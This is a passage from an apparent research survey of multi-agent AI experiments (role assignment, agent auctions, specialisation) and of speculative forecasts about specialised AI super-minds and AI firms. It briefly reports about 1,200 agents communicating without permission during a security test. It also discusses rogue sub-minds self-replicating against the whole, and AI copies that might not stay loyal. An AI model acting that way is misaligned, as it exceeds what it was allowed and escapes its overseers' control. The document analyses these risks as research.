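A patchwork AGI might also be hard to recognise. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a network could form without anyone releasing it, as agents from different companies start to use one another. People could be part of it too, doing narrow or physical jobs for agents that set the goals. Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled markets for agents as one safeguard. They also suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working together. A patchwork AGI could emerge gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly if a new coordinating program matched tasks to agents better and made the network much more capable without any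 improvement in the agents themselves.

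## Experiments with AI agents that divide work, 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now test whether a group of AI agents does better than one good agent, and whether the agents in the group specialise. They use "specialisation" to mean three different things. The first is an assigned role, where the designer tells one agent to plan and another to check. The second is a temporary role, which an agent chooses for itself within one task and then drops. The third is lasting specialisation, which carries over from task to task because training has changed the agent's weights (the numbers inside the model) or because the agent keeps its own instructions or memories. This third kind is the most like a surgeon's skill, since losing the agent could mean losing the ability.

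### Roles assigned by a designer

A common design has three agents: a planner that breaks the problem down, an executor that solves it, and a reviewer that decides whether to submit the answer. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of this kind with teams in which all three agents had the same general instructions. Each team used copies of one model, and both kinds of team had the same budget.

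The role instructions divided the work. On competition mathematics, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12 per cent of first rounds with roles, and in at least 84 per cent without them. But this did not improve the first answers. Two of the three models did about equally well with and without roles, and the third did 5 percentage points better without them. Becker and Murphy's economic model predicts no gain when workers learn nothing by specialising, and a copy told to plan gains no knowledge of planning from the instruction.

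Roles mattered more after a wrong answer. An evaluator that knew the solution rejected wrong answers and gave a hint, but a team got this help only if its reviewer agreed to submit an answer. On mathematics problems that Google's gemma-4 got wrong at first, teams with roles submitted 1.27 answers on average and eventually solved 22 per cent, while teams without roles submitted 3.20 and solved 61 per cent. The researchers then kept the role instructions but had teams submit an answer in every round, even if the reviewer objected. In a sample of 400 problems, this raised the correction rate for failures from 20 to 61 per cent.

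Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from the reviewer's veto, not from separating planning and solving. A strict reviewer would be more useful where checks are expensive or a wrong answer does harm. When Yang and colleagues enforced the roles more strictly, using rigid message formats, between 8 and 17 per cent of runs never finished because an agent kept producing messages that broke the rules.

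### When more agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several team structures, all set by the designer. The study covered 180 configurations, according to a summary by two of the researchers (Kim and Liu, 2026, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*). Teams did much better than single agents on work that splits into parallel parts, but every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse on sequential tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

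One reason is that every system had the same total reasoning budget, which averaged about 4,800 tokens per attempt. Four agents sharing that budget have about 1,200 tokens each, and they spend some of those on messages. The number of exchanges grew as the number of agents to the power of 1.724, so doubling the size of a team multiplied its exchanges by about 3.3. Kim and colleagues concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left to reason well. This limit depends on the fixed budget, but a company that adds agents can also buy more computing.

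The same study reported that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for agents that talked to one another and 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. The figure of 17.2 comes from an analysis of the agents' working records, where an error need not spoil the final result. In the study's statistical analysis, error amplification did not significantly predict how well a system performed. The figure can't mean that teams failed 17 times as often on hard tasks, because if one agent fails 10 per cent of the time, 17 times as often would be 170 per cent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a tighter limit. If each of $n$ agents makes an error with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them does is no more than $np$, so the team can fail at most $n$ times as often as a single agent.

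Later comparisons also favour single agents on average, though by much less. *PACE* (2026) pooled results from many studies. Teams trailed a single agent's first attempt by about 3 percentage points across 358 comparisons, but one study supplied half of these, and the gap shrinks to 1 point if every study counts equally. When the single agent could make several attempts, teams trailed by 5 points. In one set of experiments, teams led by almost 8 points when the limit was 100 thinking tokens, which cut a single agent off mid-reasoning, but at 500 tokens the single agent was already ahead.

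*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes mathematical arguments for and against dividing work among agents. A summary cannot contain more information about a problem than the text it summarises, so with equal budgets, an agent that keeps all its own work in view should have an advantage over a chain of agents that pass notes. But a model can make more mistakes as the record of its work gets longer, and a new agent starts without that record. One research group completed a million-step task without an error by giving each step to a new agent.

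The paper combines the two effects in a model of task length. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a fresh agent makes 1 mistake per 1,000 steps. If it carries on alone, its error rate rises by 0.1 per 1,000 with every step, until it levels off at 10 per 1,000. Passing the work to a fresh agent avoids this rise but causes 4 mistakes per 1,000 handovers. Over $L$ steps, the extra mistakes per 1,000 runs are

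$$\text{one agent: } 0.1 \times \frac{L(L-1)}{2} \qquad \text{a new agent for each step: } 4(L-1)$$

A single agent and the chain do equally well at $L = 80$, with the single agent better below that length and the chain better above it. The single agent's error rate can rise by at most 9 mistakes per 1,000, so the chain would never do better if each handover caused 10. Dividing the work helps because each agent has less to keep track of, even if all the agents have the same skills.

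Companies already run large teams of AI agents. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Kimi's Agent Swarm can split a job among up to 300 sub-agents. Anthropic's research system has a coordinator that runs several agents in parallel, and the company attributes most of the system's advantage to the extra tokens they use. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran sixteen agents that took jobs from a shared list. Working in parallel stopped helping when only one large bug remained, because the agents got in each other's way trying to fix it.

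### Roles chosen for one task

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) let agents choose their own roles. In the most successful arrangement, the agents took turns in a fixed order. Each one read the finished work of those before it, then named its own role and contributed, or decided it had nothing to add. With 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, this arrangement scored 0.875 on a quality scale from 0.25 to 1, compared with 0.767 when a coordinating agent assigned the roles. Two other models showed similar gains. Agents that chose at the same time did much worse because they could not see one another's choices and often duplicated roles.

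Across the experiments, groups of 8 agents used 5,006 different role names. Groups of 64 used 5,010, and more than half of those names appeared only once. The agents invented new roles for each task instead of keeping fixed ones. The evidence for temporary roles is strong, but the count probably exaggerates their variety, because a model can give the same kind of work many different names.

Roles became more stable in a different arrangement, where the system recorded each agent's skills and assigned work accordingly. Whether the same kind of agent becomes a lasting specialist may therefore depend on whether there is a record of its past work.

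The temporary arrangement has an advantage when agents fail. When Dochkina removed agents from groups of 32, including the best-connected agent, quality recovered within one round, as one would expect from copies that can take any role. But working in turn is slow, because the last agent cannot start until all the others have finished.

Other AI models gave all these scores, and the tasks were artificial. In the largest test, going from 64 agents to 256 made no significant difference to quality, and about 45 per cent of the 256 did nothing. But the tasks in that test were simple and came from a single field, and the smaller groups already scored 0.964, which left almost no room for improvement.

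### Specialists that last

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained agents to play simple games and looked at which tasks each agent did. In one game, Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard. Apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, but cleaning it earns no direct reward. The agents shared one small base model, and each had its own low-rank adaptation (a small correction to the weights). Training rewarded every agent for the number of apples the whole team ate.

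Seven agents were trained without assigned roles. Afterwards, three ate apples, three cleaned the river and ate none, and one hardly moved. This specialisation is lasting and is stored in the agents' weights. When all seven shared a single correction instead of having separate weights, they behaved alike, and the team averaged 0.1 apples per game instead of 93. Separate weights alone did not guarantee specialisation, however. In a version where agents wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from a short menu, all seven became eaters.

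In the cooking game Overcooked, the same method produced high scores without cooperation. Two cooks worked in separate halves of a kitchen, each with everything needed to make soup. One did nearly all the work while the other waited in 72 per cent of its decisions. The researchers then changed the layout so that neither cook could make soup without ingredients or equipment from the other side. The pair learned to pass items across the counter and delivered 7.6 soups per game, while either cook alone in that kitchen delivered none.

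The cooks cooperated only when the layout required it, and one capable cook was enough when it could reach everything. This fits the economic theory better than the idea that groups naturally divide their work. But Mao and Perrault used small models, of 2 to 4 billion parameters, and checked the exact split between cleaners and eaters in only one training run.

Specialisation can also last without any change to the model. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, simulated a village of 18 agents that produced three goods over 30 rounds and needed all three. The agents discussed who should make what, and remembered their relationships from round to round. Their division of labour soon stopped changing. Its stability score reached 0.972 when the agents had similar skills, and 0.985 when different groups started out better at different goods. The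 agents' specialisation existed only in their memories and habits. The researchers also instructed them to reason about emotions, ethics and social ties, so the stability may partly reflect the researchers' assumptions about village life.

### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, used a market to decide which agents act and which survive. Their agents share one model whose weights never change and differ only in their written instructions. Each agent has an amount of virtual money and a fixed bid. A task then goes as follows:

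1. Each agent looks at the work so far and decides whether it could contribute.
2. Among those that could, the highest bidder wins the right to take the next step.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step. The first winner pays the system.
4. The auctions repeat until the task ends, and the last agent to act collects any reward.

Suppose the reward for a correct answer is 10, and a planner, an executor and a verifier win in turn with bids of 2, 5 and 7.

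| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit if the answer is right | Profit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Executor | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Verifier | 7 | 10 or nothing | 3 | −7 |

The planner earns money by leaving the work in a state that the executor will pay for. If the final answer is wrong, the verifier bears the whole loss, even if the planner made the mistake. But a verifier that keeps buying bad work runs out of money, and the executor then has to sell to a lower bidder or not at all. Losses therefore eventually reach the earlier agents, and nobody has to work out who caused each failure.

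Agents also pay rent from time to time, so one that never wins an auction eventually runs out of money too. The system removes bankrupt agents and adds new ones. Some are copies of the richest agent with small changes to their instructions, and others are corrected versions of agents that failed. Each new agent bids slightly more than its strongest rival, which guarantees it at least one turn. It loses money if the turn is worth less than its bid, but if the turn is worth more, it makes money and its descendants bid slightly higher. Bids therefore move towards what each step is worth.

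The designers chose the starting roles, such as planner, executor and verifier. Lasting specialisation developed later and was stored in instructions that successful agents passed on to their copies. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an account from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that the groups had 10 to 17 agents.

On mathematics problems, a group of agents running on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved from 15.9 per cent to a best result of 57.0 per cent, with a mean of 43.9 per cent. A single agent using the same model scored 51.9 per cent, but it could write answers of any length, whereas the agents in the group could write only short ones. Its score was also a published figure for the model, not the result of giving one agent the same practice and computing as the group. John says that Qi and colleagues plan a comparison with equal budgets.

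When the researchers removed the auction in a financial research task, the mean score fell from 52.5 to 48.0 per cent and the best score from 65.0 to 58.5. Removing the corrected versions of failed agents lowered the mean to 26.0, and removing the copies of rich agents lowered it to 33.5. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from rewriting instructions and keeping the better ones, and less of it from the auction. The test had only 20 questions, so the 4.5 points lost without the auction amount to less than one question.

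Qi and colleagues also added a generalist that could use all four research tools, while every other agent could use only one. Its descendants multiplied briefly, then dwindled to a single agent, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. The generalist had collected long instructions for many situations, and narrower agents outbid it on particular steps. This is some evidence against the view that a generalist will absorb every specialist's work, although the generalist and the specialists used the same model and the run included only 30 training tasks.

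In a scientific research task, the executor, one kind of specialist, took on a broader role. Descendants of a single executor were responsible for nine of the eleven successful training attempts. Their instructions came to include checks that the verifier had once supplied, and the market's chains of agents became shorter, with fewer roles. Selection can reduce the division of labour as well as create it when an agent can take over another agent's job by adding a few lines to its instructions.

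### Agents that set their own prices

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues argue that the agents in Economy of Minds are not really economic actors, because they do not adjust their behaviour to earn more. In their own system, each agent had a small additional network that learned how much to bid, while the language model that did the work stayed the same. They chose each agent's documents and instructions, so the agents learned only how to bid.

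In the main test, pairs of agents sold information from four separate collections of documents, and another agent combined what they found into an answer. All the agents used a small, cheap Gemini model.

| System | Correct answers | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| Market, small model | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| One agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |

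The market performed fairly close to the larger model at about a tenth of the cost. The saving was 19.7-fold for the agents alone, but 10.4-fold after including a central assessor that rated how relevant each agent was to the task. The market still needed this shared service to work well. It also needed a suitable method for learning to bid. Another method produced only 40 per cent correct answers, worse than the single small agent.

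The saving depends on the task. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the market got 85.0 per cent right and one small agent got 84.8 per cent, but the market cost about eight times as much with the assessor included.

Gemp and colleagues also found that such a market can collapse when an agent has only one possible buyer. For example, one agent might translate French into Spanish and have no one to sell the result to except an agent that translates it into English. The buyer learns to offer almost nothing, so the seller cannot cover its costs and goes bankrupt. The seller's own suppliers then have one buyer fewer, and the bankruptcies spread back along the chain. In the experiment, the whole network failed in this way, although every agent could still do its job.

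Competition between agents with slightly different costs prevented the collapse. With two agents at each step, two of the four bidding methods worked, and with four agents, all four methods did. Exact copies would cause the opposite problem, because they would bid until nobody made a profit, leaving their owners no reason to take part. Because AI agents are easy to copy, a market for them may need some lasting difference between competitors, such as private data or cheaper hardware.

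Agents can also trade badly when many buyers and sellers compete. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment on human traders that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private limit on the price they should accept. Economic theory predicts six trades per round at a price of $2. In Smith's experiment, people came close to this within five rounds, although none of them knew everyone's limits.

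The AI traders did worse. In the fifth round, prices typically differed from $2 by 3.5 per cent among humans, 11.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 28.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 averaged only two to four trades per round, because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent until they ran out of turns. A limit higher than 300 turns might have helped, but waiting and haggling are part of the transaction cost, and these agents seemed to put too little weight on the risk of making no deal. The designer assigned the roles of buyer and seller, so the experiment tested trade and could not show specialisation emerging.

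### Newer models

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and several used much weaker ones.

| Experiment | Source of the roles | Kind of specialisation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Designer | Assigned | Models available in 2025 |
| Dochkina | The agents | Temporary in the main experiment | Eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v3.2 |
| Qi and colleagues | Designer, then selection | Lasting, in instructions | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B for mathematics; newer models elsewhere |
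| Ji and colleagues | Repeated interaction | Lasting, in memory | Mainly DeepSeek-V3 |
| Mao and Perrault | Training | Lasting, in weights | Four small Qwen and Gemma models |
| Struski and colleagues | Designer | Assigned | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemp and colleagues | Designer | Assigned work, lasting bidding habits | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Flash-Lite |
| Yang and colleagues | Designer | Assigned | gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B |

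Better models seem to work better in teams. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that only models above a certain level of performance could run a multi-agent system effectively. In one of Dochkina's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5 per cent better when it could choose its own roles, while the weaker GLM-5 did 9.6 per cent worse.

But a better model also needs a team less. In *PACE*'s comparison, teams lost their advantage once a single agent had room to finish its reasoning. An agent that can keep a longer record of its work without losing accuracy can also do more before it's worth handing over to another agent. The exact losses that Kim and colleagues measured in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to today's agents. The difference between parallel and sequential work should last longer, because extra workers can't speed up a step that has to wait for the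 one before it.

Trading skill is harder to predict. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models in the market experiment, came closest to the human result. Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare model sizes, but it gives no reason to assume more capable agents will make markets work better.

### From a small group to an economy

Small experiments show that copies of one model can become lasting specialists if each copy's weights can change separately, and that a chain of capable agents can collapse because each has only one buyer. Such a failure could occur in a much larger economy, although real firms have remedies that these agents lacked, such as long contracts or merging with a supplier. Imas, Koh and Legg (October 2026) model when AI agents would combine into firms.

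The experiments provide much less evidence about how far specialisation would go. A test of Adam Smith's argument about the size of the market would have to give a growing population a growing amount of varied work. Adding agents to a simple task that a smaller group already does well, as in the test with 256 agents, leaves most of the new agents with nothing to do. Larger groups may also need so much more coordination that it cancels the gains seen in a group of ten. Much larger groups have formed, including the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated without permission during an OpenAI security test in July 2026, but that was not a controlled experiment on the division of labour.

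The agents also had little chance to become dependent on one another's skills. Most shared a general model and could do one another's jobs given the same instructions and tools. In the divided kitchen, removing one cook stopped all production because the other could not reach the equipment. In a large economy of copied agents, the hardest to replace might likewise be those with exclusive access to data, machines or permissions.

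No group had to obtain its own chips or electricity, repair its computers or train its successors. The researchers supplied all of that, along with the tasks and the rewards. Even a group that divided its work perfectly would therefore reveal little about whether AI agents could sustain an economy by themselves.

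## Minds that specialise like cells: Beren Millidge's forecast of 2026

Experiments with a few dozen agents cannot show how a civilisation of AIs would divide its work over a long time, so forecasts of this must rely on argument. Beren Millidge made one such forecast in a talk in San Diego in December 2025 and developed it in an essay of July 2026. He expects most AI minds to become as specialised as liver cells. They would lose the ability to live alone, but together they would form larger minds that could. Millidge calls the essay "ultimately speculative", and it relies on reasoning and analogies, not measurements.

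### Five assumptions

The essay assumes that:

1. Many AIs exist, and neither one AI nor a small group has taken over.
2. Minds are modular, so they can exchange skills as add-on parts.
3. Computing power, storage and above all bandwidth (how much data a connection carries per second) increase enormously.
4. AIs can share their internal states directly, and can merge.
5. Minds still keep some individuality, and have not all dissolved into one or become identical.

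Millidge defends the first assumption in the talk. He expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns, which would make it hard for one AI to get far ahead of the rest. He also points to plankton, which compete fiercely in nearly uniform water but remain diverse. One reason is frequency-dependent selection. When one type becomes common, others gain more by evolving ways to counter it, which reduces its advantage.

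The third and fourth assumptions describe abilities that AI systems have only in limited form today. Most agents exchange text, but Millidge expects them to exchange embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers that represent meaning inside a neural network. He compares human language to a port that only one ship a day can leave, and expects communication between AIs to resemble modern trade, with thousands of ports.

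### Working out an answer or looking it up

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren had earlier distinguished two ways to solve a problem. Direct optimisation works out the answer when the problem arises. Amortised optimisation learns from many solved problems beforehand, so each new one takes little computation. A chess program that searches through possible moves needs only the rules and a lot of computing, while one that relies on learned patterns can move almost at once but must first be trained on millions of games. According to *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*, learned methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch.

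People use both methods, acting on habit in familiar situations and planning when a task is new and important. The Go program AlphaGo also combined them, using trained neural networks to guide its search through possible moves.

In the essay, Millidge applies the distinction to a whole civilisation. Someone who follows a video to repair a tap reuses another person's work, and so does a scientist who begins a project by reading earlier papers. He compares these stored answers to capital, such as machinery, because they take effort to produce, can be used many times and need maintenance. For example, many websites from the 1990s no longer work because links have broken and browsers have changed.

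As a made-up example, suppose an answer takes 100 units of computing to work out, 200 to keep findable and readable for ten years, and 5 each time someone uses it. Using it $n$ times takes $300 + 5n$ units if the civilisation stores it, and $100n$ if it works out the answer each time. Storage therefore takes less computing if the answer is used at least four times. Millidge expects better technology to make maintenance and retrieval more efficient, so that a growing share of answers is worth keeping.

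Millidge pictures everything a civilisation has worked out as a ball. Original thinking happens at the surface and pushes it outwards, while anyone can easily reuse the answers inside. If the radius grows tenfold, the surface grows a hundredfold and the volume a thousandfold. Original thinking therefore becomes ten times rarer relative to the stock of answers.

Millidge presents the ball as a metaphor, and it works much less well if knowledge can grow in more than three dimensions. When an ordinary ball doubles in volume, the ratio of its surface to its volume falls by about a fifth. In 1,000 dimensions, it falls by less than 0.1 per cent. Original thinking could also become rare as a share of answers but still use much of the computing. If a civilisation uses 1 unit of computing to look up each of 999 answers and 1,000 units to work out one new answer, the new answer takes about half the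 total.

### From stored answers to narrow minds

Millidge argues that humans are generalists because our ancestors had to survive without books, trade networks or machines. Each person therefore combines curiosity, memory, planning and a drive to survive. A mind created inside an advanced civilisation could rely on others for most of what it needed. Each such mind would still do original work, but only in a narrow field.

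However, stored answers do not produce specialists by themselves. Millidge calls large language models perhaps the ultimate amortisation machines, because they make existing knowledge so easy to retrieve, yet those models are generalists. His essay on modular minds (Beren, 2023) compares AIs that exchange code and skills to bacteria that exchange genes. A bacterium that picks up a useful gene gains an ability and can still live alone, so the comparison suggests adaptable generalists rather than specialists like liver cells.

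Higher bandwidth could even reduce specialisation. Millidge suggests that the stored skills of future minds might take up petabytes or exabytes (millions or billions of gigabytes). A link carrying a trillion bits per second would take a little over two hours to copy a petabyte and about three months to copy an exabyte. At that speed, asking a specialist for an answer would often be quicker than copying the skill. A link a million times faster would copy the exabyte in eight seconds, so minds could copy skills they would otherwise need specialists for.

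Specialists would then need some other advantage, such as being cheaper to run. In the talk, Millidge argues that a being with a limited energy budget cannot be the best at everything. This is a plausible reason for narrow minds to survive, but he does not estimate how much cheaper they would be. The forecast depends on the size of the saving, because a small one would not cover the transaction costs.

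Today's AI systems offer little evidence of extreme specialisation. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), observes that agents in current groups are often only superficially specialised, because they are general models given different instructions. Such groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from having different skills. The report gives arguments both for and against this continuing.

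### Outsourcing and merging

Better communication makes it cheaper for one mind to hire another, but it also makes a large mind cheaper to run. Coase noticed the same about the telephone and firms. Suppose a job costs 12 units to outsource and 10 to coordinate inside one mind. If better links halve both costs, doing it inside is still cheaper, at 5 units against 6. If they halve the internal cost but cut the outsourcing cost by three-quarters, outsourcing is cheaper, at 3 units against 5.

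Millidge points out that firms and states have grown much larger with modern communication, which has not split the economy into tiny firms. In the talk, he uses ancient Egypt to explain what held back earlier empires. Conquered land could pay for more troops, who could conquer more land, but a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself instead and stay in constant contact with it, although a copy with different instructions or experiences might not stay loyal.

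Millidge argues that if coordination became nearly perfect, extreme outsourcing and complete merging would look much the same. A liver cell outsources almost everything, including reproduction, to other cells, but the body as a whole can survive and reproduce. So when cells specialise, self-sufficiency "simply moves up one level", as Millidge puts it, from the cell to the body.

He applies the same reasoning to companies. If dealing with outsiders cost almost nothing, separate firms would adjust to one another so closely that they would act like one giant firm. He mentions an existing worry that index funds, which hold shares in many competing companies, give those companies similar incentives and weaken competition between them.

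Both outcomes would make the parts depend on one another, but they would distribute power differently. In a market, a customer can leave a bad supplier and a firm can refuse a plan that others accept, while a component of a merged mind may be unable to do either. Parts that depend on one another also do not necessarily form a self-sufficient whole. AI lawyers, accountants and programmers could rely completely on one another and still need someone else to make their chips and electricity.

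### The speed of light

Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a larger mind takes longer to act as one. In the talk, Millidge estimated that thoughts in an Earth-sized mind would take seconds. That estimate is too high, because light crosses the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds. He also described a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of machinery around a star, as several light-minutes across. That is too small for a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would be nearly 17 light-minutes across.

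The last column of the table shows how many times one side could ask a question and receive a reply if neither side spent any time thinking.

| Distance | Travel time of light, one way | Exchanges possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 1 microsecond | 500,000 a second |
| Earth's diameter | 0.04 seconds | 12 a second |
| Earth to Moon | 1.3 seconds | 23 a minute |
| Earth to Sun | 8.3 minutes | 87 a day |
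| 20 times the Earth–Sun distance | 2.8 hours | 4 a day |
| Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 12 a century |

These times are for light travelling in a straight line through a vacuum. A signal through a glass cable to the far side of the Earth takes longer, about a tenth of a second, because the route is longer and light moves more slowly in glass.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, had already studied how communication delays and other physical limits would constrain very large minds. Whether a delay matters depends on how fast the parts work, so *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* compares the time a signal takes to cross a mind with the time its parts need for one processing step. Signals take up to 100 milliseconds to cross the human brain, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the slowest signals take about as long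 as ten processing steps.

If the parts of an Earth-sized mind also took 100 steps a second, a signal would cross it in about four steps. It is therefore still reasonable for Millidge to conclude that such a mind could think roughly as fast as a person. But if its parts took a billion steps a second, they would complete more than 40 million while one signal crossed. To keep the delay to ten steps, as in the brain, the mind could be at most 3 metres wide.

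Faster parts therefore make it harder for a large mind to act as one. In electronic markets, for example, trading machines decide so quickly that they cannot usefully communicate with similar machines more than a few kilometres away, according to a reader's comment on *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*.

Millidge considers minds that take minutes to hours to coordinate, which could have a radius of one to ten times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Such a mind could agree on a plan for the next century, but its regions would have to deal with urgent problems, such as a fire, on their own. The speed of light therefore limits how far the regions can give up independent judgement, even if they cooperate perfectly.

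### General-purpose outposts

Millidge expects the machines that establish settlements around other stars to remain generalists. Even at the nearest star, they would wait more than eight years for an answer from our solar system. They might arrive at an unfamiliar asteroid and have to find materials, generate power, repair themselves and eventually build a civilisation. They could carry a large library of stored answers, but would have to adapt it to unforeseen conditions.

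Millidge compares these machines to the germline, the reproductive cells that pass on the instructions for a whole body. Most minds in the home civilisation would be more like body cells, because they would never need to start a civilisation alone.

Distance also makes it harder to keep aims aligned. A settlement that exchanged only a few messages a century with its founders might develop different values. If an AI expected this, Millidge argues, it might see no benefit in sending settlers. The size of a civilisation with common aims would then depend on how reliably its members could create successors that kept them.

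The same reasoning applies to any place on Earth that might lose its connection, such as a ship or a remote mine. Millidge does not discuss these cases, but they give even a highly specialised economy a reason to keep some general-purpose systems.

### Costs that faster communication leaves in place

Millidge thinks that most of the cost of using an outside supplier comes from explaining the job, keeping some control over it and checking the result, not from the transaction itself. Firms therefore tend to buy standard, clearly specified products from one another and do open-ended work themselves. He treats lawyers as an exception, and suspects this is because firms need them only occasionally, the stakes are high and licensing restricts who can do the work.

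Greater bandwidth would make explaining a task easier, since one AI could give another all its background knowledge. It would help less with checking. A program can quickly confirm that a list of names is in alphabetical order, but no such test exists for whether a research programme will lead to an important discovery. Millidge also thinks good research requires people who care about the question, because nobody can specify the result in advance. These difficulties favour merging over outsourcing, but a merged mind could still misjudge its own research.

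In the talk, Millidge suggests that AIs might read one another's internal states, which could make deception almost impossible. People cannot yet reliably read the internal states of the models they build. Rival owners would also have a reason to refuse such access, because it could reveal trade secrets and customers' data. Even an honest AI could be wrong, so buyers would still need to check its work.

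Specialists also need to understand one another's outputs. Millidge acknowledges that a stored skill may be in an old format by the time someone wants it. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection in 2008, that separately trained AIs would represent knowledge differently. If each pair of specialists needed its own translator, 1,000 specialists would need nearly 500,000 translators. With a shared standard, each specialist would need only one, but all of them would depend on that standard, so a flaw in it could lead to a common-cause failure.

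### Selection and rival minds

Designers would have to supply a super-mind's defences because, like today's groups of agents, it would lack the long history of selection that gave bodies theirs. If it filled the solar system, it would also have no similar minds nearby to compete with, so selection could not favour the super-minds whose parts cooperated best.

Millidge suggests a different reason to expect cooperation. A mind would want to join a larger one only if it found the larger mind's values acceptable, so a super-mind with broadly appealing values could attract more members. He compares this to the spread of liberal societies, which let people with different beliefs work together. The comparison assumes that small minds are free to refuse, but a powerful coalition could leave those that refused much worse off. It also doesn't explain why minds would remain loyal after joining.

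He also considers futures in which minds come together for a project and then separate, as the cells of a slime mould do. Each mind would have to remain able to live alone, which would limit how far it could specialise. The agents in Dochkina's experiments, which chose roles for one task and then dropped them, were closer to this than to the cells of a body.

Another possibility is a stable balance among rivals. Every kind of mind might have weaknesses, and if one kind became dominant, the others would have more reason to exploit its weaknesses. Millidge now leans against this in the very long run, because he expects that minds with enormous computing power could remove such weaknesses. But he admits that this may reflect a lack of imagination. The first worms could not have imagined human intelligence, yet humans still have exploitable weaknesses.

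Some AIs might want to stay independent, though Millidge doubts that this preference would survive competition from minds willing to merge. He pays little attention to law and ownership, which may matter long before competition on cosmic timescales does. Governments and companies could keep their AI systems separate even if merging them would be more efficient.

### Parts that turn against the whole

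Millidge expects super-minds to suffer from an equivalent of cancer, in which some of the smaller minds inside them start reproducing for their own benefit. He regards alignment as the super-minds' defence against this.

Distance would make a central defence slow. Suppose a rogue part could copy itself every ten minutes in a mind with a radius ten times the Earth–Sun distance. A warning would take 2.8 hours to cross that mind, and by then one rogue could have become about 65,000, if it had enough computers. The rogues could not spread faster than the warning, but they could take over their own region before help arrived, so each region would need its own defences.

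Narrow skills could limit the damage, since a part that can only translate documents has no obvious way to obtain power or computers. But Millidge also assumes that minds can acquire new skills by exchanging modules, so a part may not stay narrow. Restricting which modules and machines each part can use would give more protection than specialisation alone.

A civilisation of specialists might also cope badly with new problems. Beren argues that learned solutions tend to become unreliable far outside the examples they were learned from. Such a civilisation could handle familiar failures efficiently and still have too few minds able to work out how to respond to a new one. Generalists could help, and it might not need many. By analogy, fewer than 1 per cent of the cells in the alga *Volvox carteri* are reproductive.

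But reproductive cells start a new body rather than repair the old one. Outposts around other stars could likewise preserve a civilisation after its centre collapsed, but any help they sent, even advice, would take years to reach the survivors. General-purpose sites closer to the centre would be more useful in a crisis. They would need their own power and repair facilities, and designs different enough from the main network's that one flaw would not disable both. These sites would look wasteful in ordinary years, and owners competing on cost would be tempted to close them, much as the firms in Elliott and colleagues' model spend too little on reliable links.

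## When AI agents would form large firms: a model of October 2026

Better communication could lead separate AIs to trade more or to merge into larger units, and Beren Millidge's forecast left open which would happen. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), two economists and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, have since built a model that gives a definite condition for when AI agents would form many small firms and when they would form a few enormous ones. A firm in the model is any group of people and AI copies that produces something together, so seven copies working as a team count as one firm.

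### Competence and coordination

The model separates two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at the work itself, such as coding or writing, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, which includes communicating clearly and keeping aims aligned. It determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. A firm with $m$ members, competence $L$ and average coordination $c$ has output per member of

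$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c} \times \frac{1}{1+m}$$

The second factor is the gain from dividing the work. It rises quickly while the firm is small, then levels off, and never exceeds $e^{1.75}$, or about 5.75. The third is what members gain by building on one another's work, which grows faster when coordination is good. The last is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues. The product of the last two is $(1+m)^{c-1}$, which falls as the firm grows if $c$ is below 1 and rises if $c$ is above 1.

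To find the best size, take the logarithm of the formula and set its slope to zero:

$$\frac{1.75}{(1+m)^2} - \frac{1-c}{1+m} = 0 \quad\text{so}\quad m = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

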